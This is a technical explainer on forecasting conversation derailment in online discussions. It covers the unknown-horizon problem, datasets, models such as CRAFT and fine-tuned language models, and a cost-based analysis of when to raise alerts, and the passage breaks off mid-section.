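# When to raise an alert in an unfolding conversation: the unknown-horizon problem

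## Why a live forecaster cannot know when the event will come

Conversational forecasting is the task of estimating, during a conversation, whether some event will occur later in it, such as a personal attack or a person's abrupt departure from a counselling session. Most of the research concerns derailment, when a civil conversation turns into a personal attack or other rule-breaking hostility, because a warning before the attack gives a moderator or the participants a chance to act. A live forecaster works online, updating its estimate after each new message using only the messages posted so far, called the prefix.

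*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a dispute between two editors on a Wikipedia talk page, where editors discuss changes to an article. User A asks what a passage refers to and suggests that its dates should run from June 2010 to December 2011. User B answers that it refers to the Belgian political crisis of 2007 to 2011. A objects that this merges two crises into one and asks for reliable sources that go back to 2007. B replies sarcastically. A asks for the source again, and in the sixth comment B writes that A cannot "sanely claim" that there were two crises. No single comment is openly offensive, but a human reader can feel the tension build as A repeats the question and B dismisses it. The conversation later derails into a personal attack.

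A system that alerted after the second comment would have seen only a question and a blunt "No", and many harmless exchanges begin that way. After the fourth, it would also have seen sarcasm. Waiting until the sixth would have given it stronger evidence, but it could not have known in advance that the attack would not come in the fifth.

After message *k*, the system must either alert or wait for message *k* + 1. The choice is hard because neither the timing of the event, if it occurs at all, nor the length of the conversation is known in advance. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil named this the unknown horizon. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) restate it as a repeated decision in which an early alert may rest on too little information, a late one may come when intervention no longer helps, and more evidence is never guaranteed.

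When the event comes and when the conversation ends can both vary widely. Liu, Guberman and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram*, studied the comments under 1,134 Instagram posts, about half of which drew at least one hostile comment. The median post received its last comment ten days after it went up. The first hostile comment often arrived on the first day, but a fifth of the posts that drew hostility had no hostile comments until day five or later.

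### One prefix, several futures

The same conversation prefix can lead to an attack, a recovery or silence, depending on what somebody writes next. A better model trained on more conversations would not remove this uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues give an example from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. One speaker argued that humans cannot understand the Christian God, a second mocked the idea, and a third told the second to address the argument. The researchers had a language model write ten possible next replies and ran a forecasting model on each. The estimated chance of derailment ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, and only one of the ten replies left it high enough to trigger an alert. The second speaker's actual reply was sarcastic in a way that none of the ten were. The third speaker brushed it off, and a moderator removed the next comment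 for hostility. Ten machine-written replies are weak evidence of what people would have said, but they do show that the first three comments were about as consistent with a calm continuation as with the attack that followed.

Nobody can check this directly, since a real conversation takes only one path. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, therefore approach it through simulation. They call a moment pivotal if the expected outcome varies widely with the next reply, and they measure this as a variance:

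$$\mathrm{PIV}_k=\mathrm{Var}_{u'_{k+1}}\left[P(\text{outcome}\mid u_1,\dots,u_k,u'_{k+1})\right]$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_k$ are the messages so far and $u'_{k+1}$ is a possible next reply. A language model generates ten such replies. The conversations came from Crisis Text Line, a free service where people in crisis text with counsellors, and the outcome was whether the person in crisis stopped answering before the session ended. Counsellors took 102 seconds on average to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal, with no significant difference in the length of their replies. The gap is modest, but the method had no access to reply times, which suggests that its measure reflects something the counsellors also noticed.

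A single risk estimate (the estimated probability, given the prefix, that the event will eventually occur) does not capture this variance. If the estimate is well calibrated, its value after message *k* equals the average of the values it could take after message *k* + 1. An estimate of 0.5 may therefore describe a conversation in which every likely reply leaves the risk at 0.5, or one in which half the likely replies would move it close to 1 and the other half close to 0. In the second conversation, rereading the prefix cannot reveal which way the risk will move, because the deciding message has not been written yet.

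Researchers disagree about how much of this limit is permanent. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) distinguish error caused by insufficient data or models from error caused by unpredictability in the system itself. Their best model of how widely Twitter users would share a post explained less than half of the variance, despite unusually rich data, and they conclude that even unlimited data would leave prediction well short of certainty. These forecasts were made before any sharing began. They note that prediction is generally easier when the forecaster can watch the process as it runs, as a live forecaster does, so their figure is not an upper limit for conversations.

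Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any outcome unpredictable without stating the information available, because an error that looks irreducible with one set of measurements may shrink with another. The Instagram data support this objection. When Liu and colleagues added the comments on the author's previous post to a model that used only the words of the current comments, the AUC rose from 0.790 to 0.828. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen hostile post above a randomly chosen calm one.) More information about a conversation and its participants can therefore narrow the range of possible futures, while more past conversations with the same information about each can only improve the estimate of how often a given prefix ends badly.

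Some events leave no trace in the prefix. In 494 of the 591 hostile posts, the first hostile comment came from a user who had not commented on that post before. Liu and colleagues describe posts that received twenty innocuous comments, such as congratulations, before a newcomer wrote an insult unrelated to any of them. They call this non-sequitur hostility. With a warning required three hours ahead, their model's AUC rose from 0.71 after one observed comment to 0.92 after seven to nine, then fell when it had ten or more. Non-sequitur hostility probably explains the fall. A long calm prefix is good evidence of a calm conversation, so it misleads the model when a newcomer posts an insult.

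### From next-message risk to eventual risk

The unknown length matters for a more mechanical reason too. Suppose first that the conversation is certain to run for *n* more messages unless the event occurs. Let $h_j$ be the chance that the *j*-th message from now is the event, given the prefix and given that none of the messages in between was the event. Statisticians call such a quantity a hazard. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) defines it, for one of several types of event, as the probability that this type occurs at time *t* when nothing has occurred before *t*. The event fails to appear only if the conversation survives every step, so

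$$P(\text{event within } n \text{ messages})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1-h_j)$$

If the event has a constant 3% chance of occurring at each message, the risk that it eventually occurs is 9% over three messages, 26% over ten and 60% over thirty. The conversation's tone is the same in all three cases, which differ only in the number of messages, *n*, and a live forecaster does not know *n*.

The formula conditions on the conversation lasting. Real conversations stop, and one that has stopped can no longer derail. Ending is what statisticians call a competing event, and *Gone with the Record* (2022) explains why an analyst must model it as well: competing events remove cases before the event of interest has had the chance to occur. Let $q_j$ be the chance that the conversation ends before a *j*-th message appears, given that it got that far without the event. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic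 Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (2026) gives the chance that the event falls exactly at step *k* as a product of these terms, and adding up over all steps yields the eventual risk:

$$P(\text{event eventually})=\sum_{k\ge 1} h_k(1-q_k)\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-h_j)(1-q_j)$$

The first term, $h_1(1-q_1)$, is the next-message risk, the probability that another message appears and is the event. Each later term also requires that the conversation has neither derailed nor ended earlier.

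If the hazard stays at 3% per step, the eventual risk is about 60% when the conversation has a 2% chance of ending at each step, 21% when that chance is 10%, and under 7% when it is 30%. Two equally hostile threads can therefore need very different estimates because one is about to end. Any estimate of eventual risk depends on an assumption about the remaining length, whether the designer stated it or a model learned it from its training conversations. The later hazards are also averages over everything people might say in the meantime, so the whole calculation changes with each new message.

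### Neighbouring tasks with a fixed point in time

A forecaster who knows the deadline has to predict only whether an event will happen by then. Yan and Rahal observe that a person's vote at the next election is easier to predict than the same person's vote three elections on. In both cases the forecaster has a date and can gather evidence until then. They add that predicting *whether* somebody will have a child differs in difficulty from predicting *when*. Derailment forecasters estimate whether a conversation will derail, but timing still matters because the alert must come before the event.

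A forecast's deadline can also move forward as the text grows. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a monitor for medical text that a language model is writing. At each step, one of its signals indicates whether a confirmable medical error is likely within the next 1 to 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). A forecast that an attack will come *eventually* has no such deadline. A designer could use a similarly short window for conversations, but would then lose the early warnings that make forecasting attractive.

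A detector classifies a message as an attack or not after somebody has posted it. Unlike a forecaster, it never has to decide whether to wait for more evidence. But by the time it responds, the participants have read the attack, which is why researchers turned to forecasting.

### Two workarounds from earlier research

Before 2019 most research avoided the unknown horizon in one of two ways.

Some researchers fixed a window, usually at the start of the conversation, and made a single prediction from it. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the first comment and the first reply. These two comments do help predict derailment. Conversations that opened with hedged remarks stayed civil more often than those that opened with forceful questions, and people who guessed which of two conversations would derail were right 72% of the time. But in the Belgian dispute, a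 two-comment window ends at "No", before A's repeated questions and all of B's sarcasm. A longer window can end too late. If a conversation derails at the fourth comment, a six-comment window produces its prediction after the attack. Since derailment can come at any point, no single length suits all conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil point out that training a separate model for each length does not help much either, because someone must still decide which model's forecast to act on.

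The other approach starts from the known time of the event and works backwards. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, did this with Diplomacy, a war game in which players form alliances through private messages and often break them. They numbered the seasons of each game back from the betrayal and used only messages the two allies exchanged before their last friendly act. This was a sound way to find out whether betrayers' language changes beforehand, as they set out to do, but during a game no one can tell which friendly act is the last.

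Liu and colleagues did something similar using clock time. If the first hostile comment on a post came at 3 p.m. and they wanted a lead time of one hour, their model received every comment made before 2 p.m. They tested lead times from one to ten hours and dropped posts where hostility came too soon to leave the model any comments. The best model's AUC fell only from 0.84 at one hour to 0.82 at ten. This is good evidence that early comments hold information about hostility many hours away. It does not show how the model would perform if it ran all day, because a moderator at 2 p.m. does not know that the first hostile comment will come at 3 p.m.

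The habit persists in recent research. *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) presents a method that generates possible continuations of a conversation and uses them to make a prediction. Kim and colleagues note that the prediction always comes immediately before the final comment, which requires knowing when the conversation will end and leaves no decision about timing. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues found that some earlier evaluations assumed the conversation's length was known and others did not, so readers could not compare their scores. Anyone judging a published accuracy figure should first check whether the evaluation made this assumption.

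### The two standard datasets

Two collections of conversations supply most of the evidence on derailment.

To build the Wikipedia set, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed about 50 million conversations from the edit history of English Wikipedia's talk pages. Only about 1% of comments there are antisocial, so they first used an automatic toxicity classifier to find candidate conversations, in which either every comment scored low or a high-scoring comment followed a civil start. Crowdworkers then read the candidates. A conversation counted as derailed only if all three of its readers agreed that it ended in a personal attack, and 14% of the candidates met this test. A further round of reading removed conversations with rude comments before the attack. Finally, the researchers paired each derailed conversation with a calm one from the same talk page, to stop a model from scoring well simply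 by recognising contentious topics. The resulting set had 1,270 conversations, averaging 4.6 comments each. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later enlarged it to 4,188, adding mostly longer conversations.

For ChangeMyView, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil relied on the forum's moderators instead of crowdworkers. A conversation counts as derailed if a moderator removed a comment under Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and the comment's author had already taken part in the conversation. Each derailed conversation is paired with a calm one from the discussion of the same original post. The first version has 6,842 conversations. Tran and colleagues extended the collection period to 2022 and report 19,578 conversations. Kim and colleagues report 20,576 for the same enlarged set, and neither paper explains the difference.

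The labels suit different research questions. The Wikipedia set excludes rudeness before the attack, so a correct alert there is a real forecast. The same filter leaves few conversations that grow heated and then calm down, so Kim and colleagues concentrate on ChangeMyView. The moderators' decisions there reflect what a real community acts on, but no one has checked that the earlier comments are civil. Some successful "forecasts" on ChangeMyView may therefore be detections of hostility that a moderator let stand.

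Because of pairing, half of the conversations in both sets derail, a far higher rate than on the live sites, and this inflates some measures of performance. The paired conversations are also similar in length, which keeps a model from using length as a shortcut but also removes any real relationship between a conversation's length and its chance of derailing. The ending probabilities $q_j$ that a model learns from such data may not match those on the site where it will run.

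### Scoring a whole conversation

The system makes a decision after every message, but the datasets have only one label per conversation. Researchers therefore treat the first alert as a final prediction that the event will happen, and a conversation that ends without an alert as a prediction that it won't. Comparing the prediction with the label gives four possible outcomes.

| | The event occurs | The event does not occur |
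|---|---|---|
| **The system alerts (before the event, if there is one)** | True positive | False positive |
| **The system does not alert in time** | False negative | True negative |

The counts give three rates. Recall is the share of conversations containing the event in which the system alerted beforehand, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of calm conversations in which the system alerted, or false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. Precision is the share of conversations with an alert in which the event occurred, or true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives.

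Tran and colleagues compared 13 models on the enlarged ChangeMyView set. The most accurate, a fine-tuned language model called Gemma2 9B, had a recall of 76.1% and a false positive rate of 34.2%. Given 1,000 derailing and 1,000 calm conversations, it would alert correctly in 761 and wrongly in 342, so about 69% of its alerts would be right. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, the 69% figure depends on the even split between derailing and calm conversations.

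Because a single alert is enough to flag a conversation, the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of a calm conversation. If the system had an independent 5% chance of a false alert after each message, it would raise a false alarm in about 40% of calm ten-message conversations. The four outcomes also ignore timing, except that the alert must come before the event. In the Belgian dispute, an alert after B's first "No" and an alert after the sixth comment would both count as true positives.

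## Estimating the risk after each message

A live system needs a risk estimate for the conversation so far before it can decide whether to alert. The estimate should be the chance of an attack at any later point, but the usual training method mostly teaches a model to recognise conversations that are about to end in an attack.

### How CRAFT works

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT (Conversational Recurrent Architecture for ForecasTing), a neural network that updates its derailment forecast after every comment. Their main obstacle was that such a network needs far more examples than the few thousand labelled conversations they had. Chatbots already processed conversations comment by comment to write replies, and they learned from ordinary, unlabelled conversations. The researchers therefore trained a chatbot first and then turned it into a forecaster.

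A message encoder goes through each comment word by word, updating an internal state as it goes. Its state after the last word is a vector, $e_n$, that represents comment *n*. A conversation encoder then combines this vector with its own state from the earlier comments:

$$s_n=f(s_{n-1},e_n)$$

The result, $s_n$, represents the whole prefix up to comment *n*, and each new comment requires only one more update.

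During pre-training, a third component, the decoder, uses $s_n$ to generate the next comment. The researchers pre-trained one version on a million Wikipedia conversations and another on more than 600,000 from ChangeMyView. A model can write a plausible reply only if $s_n$ holds information about how the exchange has gone, which is also useful for forecasting. They then replaced the decoder with a small classifier, $g$, whose output becomes a probability between 0 and 1 through the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

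$$p_n=\sigma(g(s_n))$$

Finally, they trained the classifier and both encoders on the labelled conversations. When they skipped pre-training, the model did no better than random guessing.

The table compares CRAFT with simpler models on the Wikipedia set, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Model | Basis of each forecast | Accuracy | False positive rate | F1 |
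|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, fixed window | First two comments | 56.5% | 52.4% | 60.1 |
| Politeness features, fixed window | First two comments | 58.9% | 39.8% | 58.4 |
| Word counts, cumulative | All comments so far | 60.6% | 58.1% | 66.8 |
| Politeness features, sliding window | Latest two comments | 60.6% | 41.2% | 61.3 |
| CRAFT without conversation encoder | Latest comment | 64.9% | 36.9% | 65.5 |
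| CRAFT | All comments so far, in order | 66.5% | 44.1% | 69.8 |

CRAFT was about six points more accurate than the sliding window because it caught more attacks (77.1% against 62.4%), though it also raised slightly more false alarms. On ChangeMyView its accuracy was 63.4%, and it alerted in half of the calm conversations.

The researchers ran two shuffling tests to check whether CRAFT uses the order of the comments. In one, they took conversations in which CRAFT had alerted, shuffled the comments before the one that triggered the alert, and ran the model again. A model that only counts words would give the same answer. CRAFT no longer alerted at that point in about a fifth of the Wikipedia conversations and 12% of those from ChangeMyView. Some of the original risk estimates may have only just crossed the threshold, so that even a small change would cancel the alert.

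In the other, more informative test, the researchers shuffled comments throughout pre-training, training and testing, so the model could not learn from their order. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65% on Wikipedia and from 63.4% to 59.5% on ChangeMyView. Order therefore helps, but most of CRAFT's accuracy does not depend on it.

Newer models also rely heavily on the latest comment. When Tran and colleagues removed everything else from the input, Gemma2 9B's accuracy on ChangeMyView fell only from 71.0% to 68.7%. These models therefore achieve most of their measured accuracy without comparing comments, which they would need to do to notice the repeated questions in the Belgian dispute.

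### One label for many prefixes

The datasets have only one label per conversation, so researchers usually train a model on one prefix of each conversation, made up of every comment before the last, with the outcome as the label. In use, the same model must score every prefix, including prefixes that stop many comments before the end.

This blurs the difference between next-message risk and eventual risk. The two are equal one comment before the end of a conversation, and every training example comes from that point, so the model has no examples from which to learn the difference. The notation can also hide the difference. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil write CRAFT's output as $p_{\text{event}}(c_{n+1})$, which looks like it refers to comment *n* + 1, but they interpret it as the probability that the conversation will derail. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting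 of Conversation Derailment*, point out that the model is implicitly trained to predict an attack in the next turn but used to predict one in any future turn.

Suppose 100 conversations become tense at the fourth comment. In 40 of them an attack follows immediately, while in the other 60 the participants calm down and the conversation ends peacefully several comments later. The eventual risk at the tense moment is 40%. But the training set contains only 40 of the tense prefixes, all labelled as derailing, because each of the other 60 conversations contributes only its calm final prefix. The model would therefore learn that tension at this level almost always ends in an attack.

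The opposite error is also possible. If a polite exchange leads to an attack six comments later, its opening never appears in training as a separate example labeled "derails". Most short, polite prefixes in the training data come from conversations that stayed calm to the end, so the model is likely to give this one a low score.

Kim and colleagues conclude that training on final prefixes biases models towards detecting immediate tension rather than longer-term dynamics. Tran and colleagues similarly argue that when a conversation nearly derails and then recovers, the model learns from the recovery but misses the hard moments before it.

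Yuan and Singh (2023), in *Conversation Modeling to Predict Derailment*, suspected that the usual training also makes models overestimate the risk of long conversations. They added a second training target, the number of comments left before the attack. If the attack comes in the fourth comment, the targets after the first three are 3, 2 and 1. For a calm conversation the distance is in principle infinite, so they substituted the length of the longest conversation in the dataset. Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the two targets:

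$$L=\alpha L_{\text{distance}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{binary}}$$

This gives the model information about timing that a yes-or-no label lacks. Yuan and Singh got better results when they left out the shortest prefixes, which gave only weak signs of what would happen later.

### Training on partial conversations

A more direct remedy is to train on earlier prefixes, each labelled with the conversation's eventual outcome. In the made-up example, the training set would then include all 100 tense prefixes, 40 of them labelled as derailing, and a well-fitted model would estimate the risk at 40%.

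Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard tested this with BERT, a language model pre-trained on general text. They used the last three prefixes of each conversation, because using five produced many false positives. They weighted the full prefix by 1.5 and the shorter ones by 0.5, since earlier comments are less likely to contain signs of an attack.

*Conversation Derailment Forecasting with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) repeats the comparison with a model that represents the conversation as a graph, linking each comment to the ones it answers and to others by the same user. In this experiment, training used every prefix. The table shows the results of both experiments. Lead time is measured in comments and averaged over the derailing conversations that each model caught.

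| Dataset and model | Training prefixes | Accuracy | F1 | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BERT | Final only | 64.7% | 69.3 | 2.60 |
| | Last three | 64.3% | 68.8 | 2.85 |
| Wikipedia, graph model | Final only | 66.4% | 70.3 | 2.73 |
| | All | 65.7% | 69.9 | 2.96 |
| ChangeMyView, BERT | Final only | 62.0% | 68.5 | 3.90 |
| | Last three | 56.5% | 61.7 | 4.06 |
| ChangeMyView, graph model | Final only | 62.9% | 69.1 | 4.03 |
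| | All | 62.1% | 68.3 | 4.12 |

On Wikipedia, BERT gained an average of a quarter of a comment in lead time and lost half a point of F1. More usefully, the share of alerts that came on the last comment before the attack fell from 17.5% to 7.5% in the run that Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard examined closely. A moderator who needs time to step in might well accept a slightly lower F1 for earlier alerts.

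On ChangeMyView, BERT's F1 fell by almost seven points, and the gain in lead time was smaller. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard attribute this to noisy data. An automatic classifier found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9% of the ChangeMyView conversations, compared with 0.1% of those on Wikipedia. When one conversation supplies three training examples, a problem in its early comments can enter the training set three times.

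Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the graph model lost only 0.8 points of F1 on the same dataset. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard chose the number of prefixes and their weights using only Wikipedia conversations, so their settings may have been a poor fit for ChangeMyView. Even so, training on final prefixes gave better accuracy and F1 in all four comparisons, and it remains the usual choice.

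### The 2025 benchmark

Tran and colleagues trained 13 models on final prefixes and tested them on every prefix, without any information about when a conversation would end. They averaged five runs of each model. The table shows some of their results on the enlarged ChangeMyView set.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 81.1% | 55.5% |
| BERT-base | 65.3% | 70.1% | 39.5% |
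| RoBERTa-large | 68.6% | 73.4% | 36.1% |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 68.9% | 73.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 73.2% | 33.2% |
| Phi4 14B | 70.5% | 78.4% | 37.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 76.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 76.1% | 34.2% |

The last four are generative language models, the kind behind modern chatbots, and no other type reached 70% accuracy. Their advantage over CRAFT comes from fewer false alarms. Gemma2 missed more attacks than CRAFT, but its false positive rate was 21 points lower. The accuracy gap was smaller on Wikipedia, where Gemma2 scored 69.2% and CRAFT scored 64.8%.

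To get a probability from a generative model, the researchers gave it the conversation so far and asked whether it would derail "now or at any point in the future". They then compared the scores $z$ that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The question is clearly about eventual risk, but its wording alone does not solve the label problem because the training examples came from one comment before the end.

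### Language models without special training

A new platform may have no labelled conversations to train on. Olpadkar, Bajaj and Barrett (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Efficient Predictors of Conversational Derailment?*, tested whether general-purpose models could do the task from a prompt alone, with instructions and sometimes worked examples. They asked for a true-or-false forecast after each comment, without assuming that the end of the conversation was known. Their main accuracy figures exclude forecasts made after the first comment.

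GPT-4o reached 68.3% accuracy on Wikipedia, where its prompt included 200 examples, and 63.7% on the original ChangeMyView set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.9% and 64.7%. All of these models raised alerts very readily. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the Wikipedia attacks, but since half of the conversations are calm, its accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 50%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ChangeMyView, the rate is about 60%.

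Special training helps small models a lot. With instructions alone, Llama 3.1 8B caught 99.4% of the ChangeMyView attacks by alerting in almost every conversation, and its accuracy was 51.0%. A model of the same family and size that Tran and colleagues trained on that dataset had an accuracy of 69.6% and a false positive rate of 33.5%. Some of the gap is probably due to the prompted model's true-or-false format, which gives designers no probability to compare with a stricter threshold.

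Olpadkar and colleagues also read through the models' mistakes and found that they often confused intensity with hostility. GPT-4o wrongly predicted an attack in a heated but civil argument about whether Wikipedia could rely on screenshots of exit polls. It missed another conversation that began with polite questions about whether a book was a reliable source and derailed much later. The models did best when there was open incivility or a threat to enforce the site's rules, but a warning is least useful in those cases because a moderator can already see the trouble.

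There appear to be no published tests of 2026 frontier models on either dataset. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

### Generating the next comments

Language models are much better at recognising an attack than at predicting one. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) found that a classifier identified derailed Wikipedia conversations with 95.5% accuracy when its input included the final comment, and 65.4% without it. They tried to close this gap by generating the missing part of the conversation.

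Mistral 7B was first trained to continue online arguments, because safety training makes off-the-shelf models less likely to write offensive comments. For each test conversation, the model generated five continuations. A classifier then labeled the original conversation together with each continuation, and the majority label became the forecast. Accuracy on Wikipedia was 71.4%, compared with 64.5% for a Mistral classifier that labeled the conversation directly.

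This method assumes we know where the conversation ends. In the main test, its input was everything before the final comment, so the generator had to generate only that comment. With the first four comments as input, accuracy was 62.5%, barely above the direct classifier's 61.9%. With the first two, it was 54.5%, below the direct classifier's 56.0%. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan also list their result beside scores from earlier models that had to forecast after every comment, so its apparent lead partly reflects an easier task.

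Kim and colleagues tried a version of the idea in the live task, generating ten possible next replies and averaging the resulting risk estimates. Averaging gave 70.2% accuracy and a majority vote gave 70.0%, compared with 70.9% without the generated replies. Generated replies may still help a system decide when to hold back an alert, which is how Kim and colleagues use them in their own method.

### Learning what each comment does

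Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026), in *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, give the model extra information about speech acts during training. A speech act is what someone does by saying something, such as complaining, apologising or accusing. People complain and accuse in every community, even though their vocabulary differs, so a model that recognises these acts might need fewer examples and adapt better to a new site.

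A large language model labelled every sentence in the training conversations with acts from a list of 50, plus "other". It was instructed to choose the act a listener would perceive, so a sarcastic "Yeah, you're right" could count as disagreeing and criticising. The forecasting model then learned to predict these labels as well as the outcome. Once trained, it does not need the labels, which avoids the roughly seven seconds per comment that labelling took.

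The researchers trained on final prefixes and tested on every prefix of conversations from Wikipedia, ChangeMyView and GitHub, a site where programmers collaborate. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over several training-set sizes. Using speech acts raised this score, compared with a standard language model, from 64.1 to 66.9 on Wikipedia, from 66.7 to 67.9 on ChangeMyView, and from 57.2 to 66.8 on GitHub, which had only 538 training conversations. The standard model did slightly better when trained on all 11,802 ChangeMyView training conversations.

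These scores come from averaging the risk estimates over a whole conversation, so one brief spike counts for less. The model does not need a known endpoint, but the full average can be computed only after the conversation ends. The advantage mostly disappeared when Yuan and colleagues used the highest estimate instead, which is effectively what a live system does if it alerts the first time an estimate crosses the threshold. On GitHub, the model with speech acts scored 50.8 and the standard model scored 62.1. Speech acts seem to improve the estimates across a conversation without reliably preventing the isolated spikes that cause false alarms.

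### The fixed threshold

Once a model has produced a risk estimate $p_k$, standard practice is to alert as soon as it exceeds a fixed threshold $T$:

$$\text{alert after message }k\text{ if }p_k>T$$

Kim and colleagues found this rule throughout the earlier research, whatever the model. Tran and colleagues try different values of $T$ on conversations set aside from training and keep the one with the highest accuracy. Without this tuning, Gemma2's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 67.4% and Phi4's from 70.5% to 69.2%. Both drops are larger than the one-point spread among the four generative models in the benchmark. Some earlier papers do not mention tuning the threshold, which makes their scores hard to compare.

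Across five runs of the six best models, 28 of the 30 chosen thresholds were above 0.5, with an average of 0.65. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that the models overestimate risk at tense moments, as one would expect from training on final prefixes. But a high threshold could also help a perfectly calibrated model. With an estimate of 0.55, it might do better to wait if the next message is likely to show which way the conversation is going. We can't tell from the thresholds alone how much each explanation contributes.

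Choosing $T$ for accuracy also weights missed attacks and false alarms equally and does not reward earlier warnings. The same threshold then applies after every message, regardless of how informative the next reply is likely to be.

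## Weighing an alert now against one more message

On a real forum, a false alert might waste five minutes of a moderator's time, while a missed attack might drive a contributor away. A sensible rule for raising alerts has to account for this difference in harm, and for the system usually being able to wait for another message.

### Alert now or never

Suppose first that the system has only one chance. It must alert after the current message or stay silent for good. Let *B* be the benefit of a timely alert when the event is coming, and *F* the cost of an alert in a conversation that would have stayed calm. Silence counts as zero. If the risk estimate is *p*, the expected value of alerting is

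$$pB-(1-p)F$$

which is positive when

$$p>\frac{F}{F+B}$$

This is the break-even threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of *B* to *F*. If they are equal, the system should alert above 50%. If the benefit of a timely alert is three times the harm of a false one, the threshold falls to 25%, and if the ratio is reversed, it rises to 75%.

*B* averages over everything that may happen after the alert, including cases where a moderator never sees it or steps in and fails. With *B* = *F* = 10, the threshold is 50%. If the moderator helps only half as often as the designer assumed, *B* drops to 5 and the threshold rises to 67%.

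The formula also assumes that *p* is a true probability, so any bias from training on final prefixes or on evenly split datasets needs correcting first.

### The value of waiting

The break-even rule compares an alert with permanent silence, but a live system can also wait and decide later. If *B* = *F* = 10 and the eventual risk is 0.6, alerting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so a system following the break-even rule would alert.

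The system now receives one more message before its final decision. The table describes two conversations, each with an eventual risk of 0.6. The columns headed "and derails later" show how much of each probability comes from cases where an attack follows later.

| Next message | Case one | and derails later | Case two | and derails later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.10 | | 0.30 | |
| Calm reply | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
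| Tense reply | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In case one, a calm reply would lower the risk to 0.10/0.45, or 22%, and the system would stay silent. A tense reply would raise it to 89%, and the system would alert. Waiting would therefore lead to a correct alert with probability 0.40 and a wrong one with probability 0.05, so it is worth 0.40 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 points, more than the 2 points from alerting now.

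In case two, the risk would be 14% after a calm reply and 71% after a tense one. Waiting and alerting only after a tense reply is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.10 × 10 = 1.5, so the system should alert now. The best actions in the two cases are opposite, even though the current risk estimate and the penalties are the same.

Waiting has the same advantage in both cases. After a calm reply, an alert already raised would probably be wrong, and waiting avoids an expected loss of 2.5 points. The drawback is that the system misses any attack in the next message, an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 point in case one and 0.3 × 10 = 3 points in case two.

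The comparison works for any set of possible replies. Let $r_k$ be the next-message risk after message *k*, and let the average *E* run over everything else that could happen next, including the end of the conversation, which brings the risk to zero. The gain from waiting one message, compared with alerting now, is

$$(1-r_k)\,E\big[\max(0,\;F-p_{k+1}(F+B))\big]-r_kB$$

The first term is positive only if some reply would bring the risk below the break-even threshold. If every reply short of an attack would leave the risk at either 0.55 or 0.9, the system would alert either way, so it gains nothing by waiting. The variance that Nguyen and colleagues use to find pivotal moments is therefore only a rough guide, because it includes large swings in risk that would not change the decision. A designer could estimate the first term more directly by simulating replies.

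A fixed threshold on eventual risk can't get both cases right. Suppose they are equally common. With a threshold of 0.5, the system alerts at once in both and averages 2 points. With a threshold of 0.65, it waits in both, alerts only after a tense reply, and averages 2.5. A system that also used the next-message risk would wait in case one, alert at once in case two, and average 2.75. The higher score from waiting may be part of why Tran and colleagues' tuned thresholds averaged 0.65, although a threshold that high also makes the system wait when an attack may be one message away.

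The example forces a final decision after one more message. A real system could keep waiting, so 1.5 is the least that waiting is worth in case two. The most it could be worth is 3, if later messages let the system alert in every remaining derailment and nowhere else. To settle the matter, the system has to compare an alert now with the best it could do from the next message onwards:

$$V_k=\max\Big\{p_kB-(1-p_k)F,\;\;(1-r_k)\,E[V_{k+1}]\Big\}$$

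$V_k$ is the value of acting as well as possible from message *k* onward, and is zero once the conversation has ended. The usual way to solve such an equation is to start at the last message and work backwards. Nobody knows during a live conversation which message will be the last, so the designer must either choose a maximum length that few conversations reach or assume a probability of ending at each message.

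### When a late alert is worth less

So far, an alert has been worth 10 points whether the attack was one message away or twenty. But a moderator alerted only one message before an attack may not have time to read the thread. Suppose that alert is worth only 4 points, while any earlier one is still worth 10.

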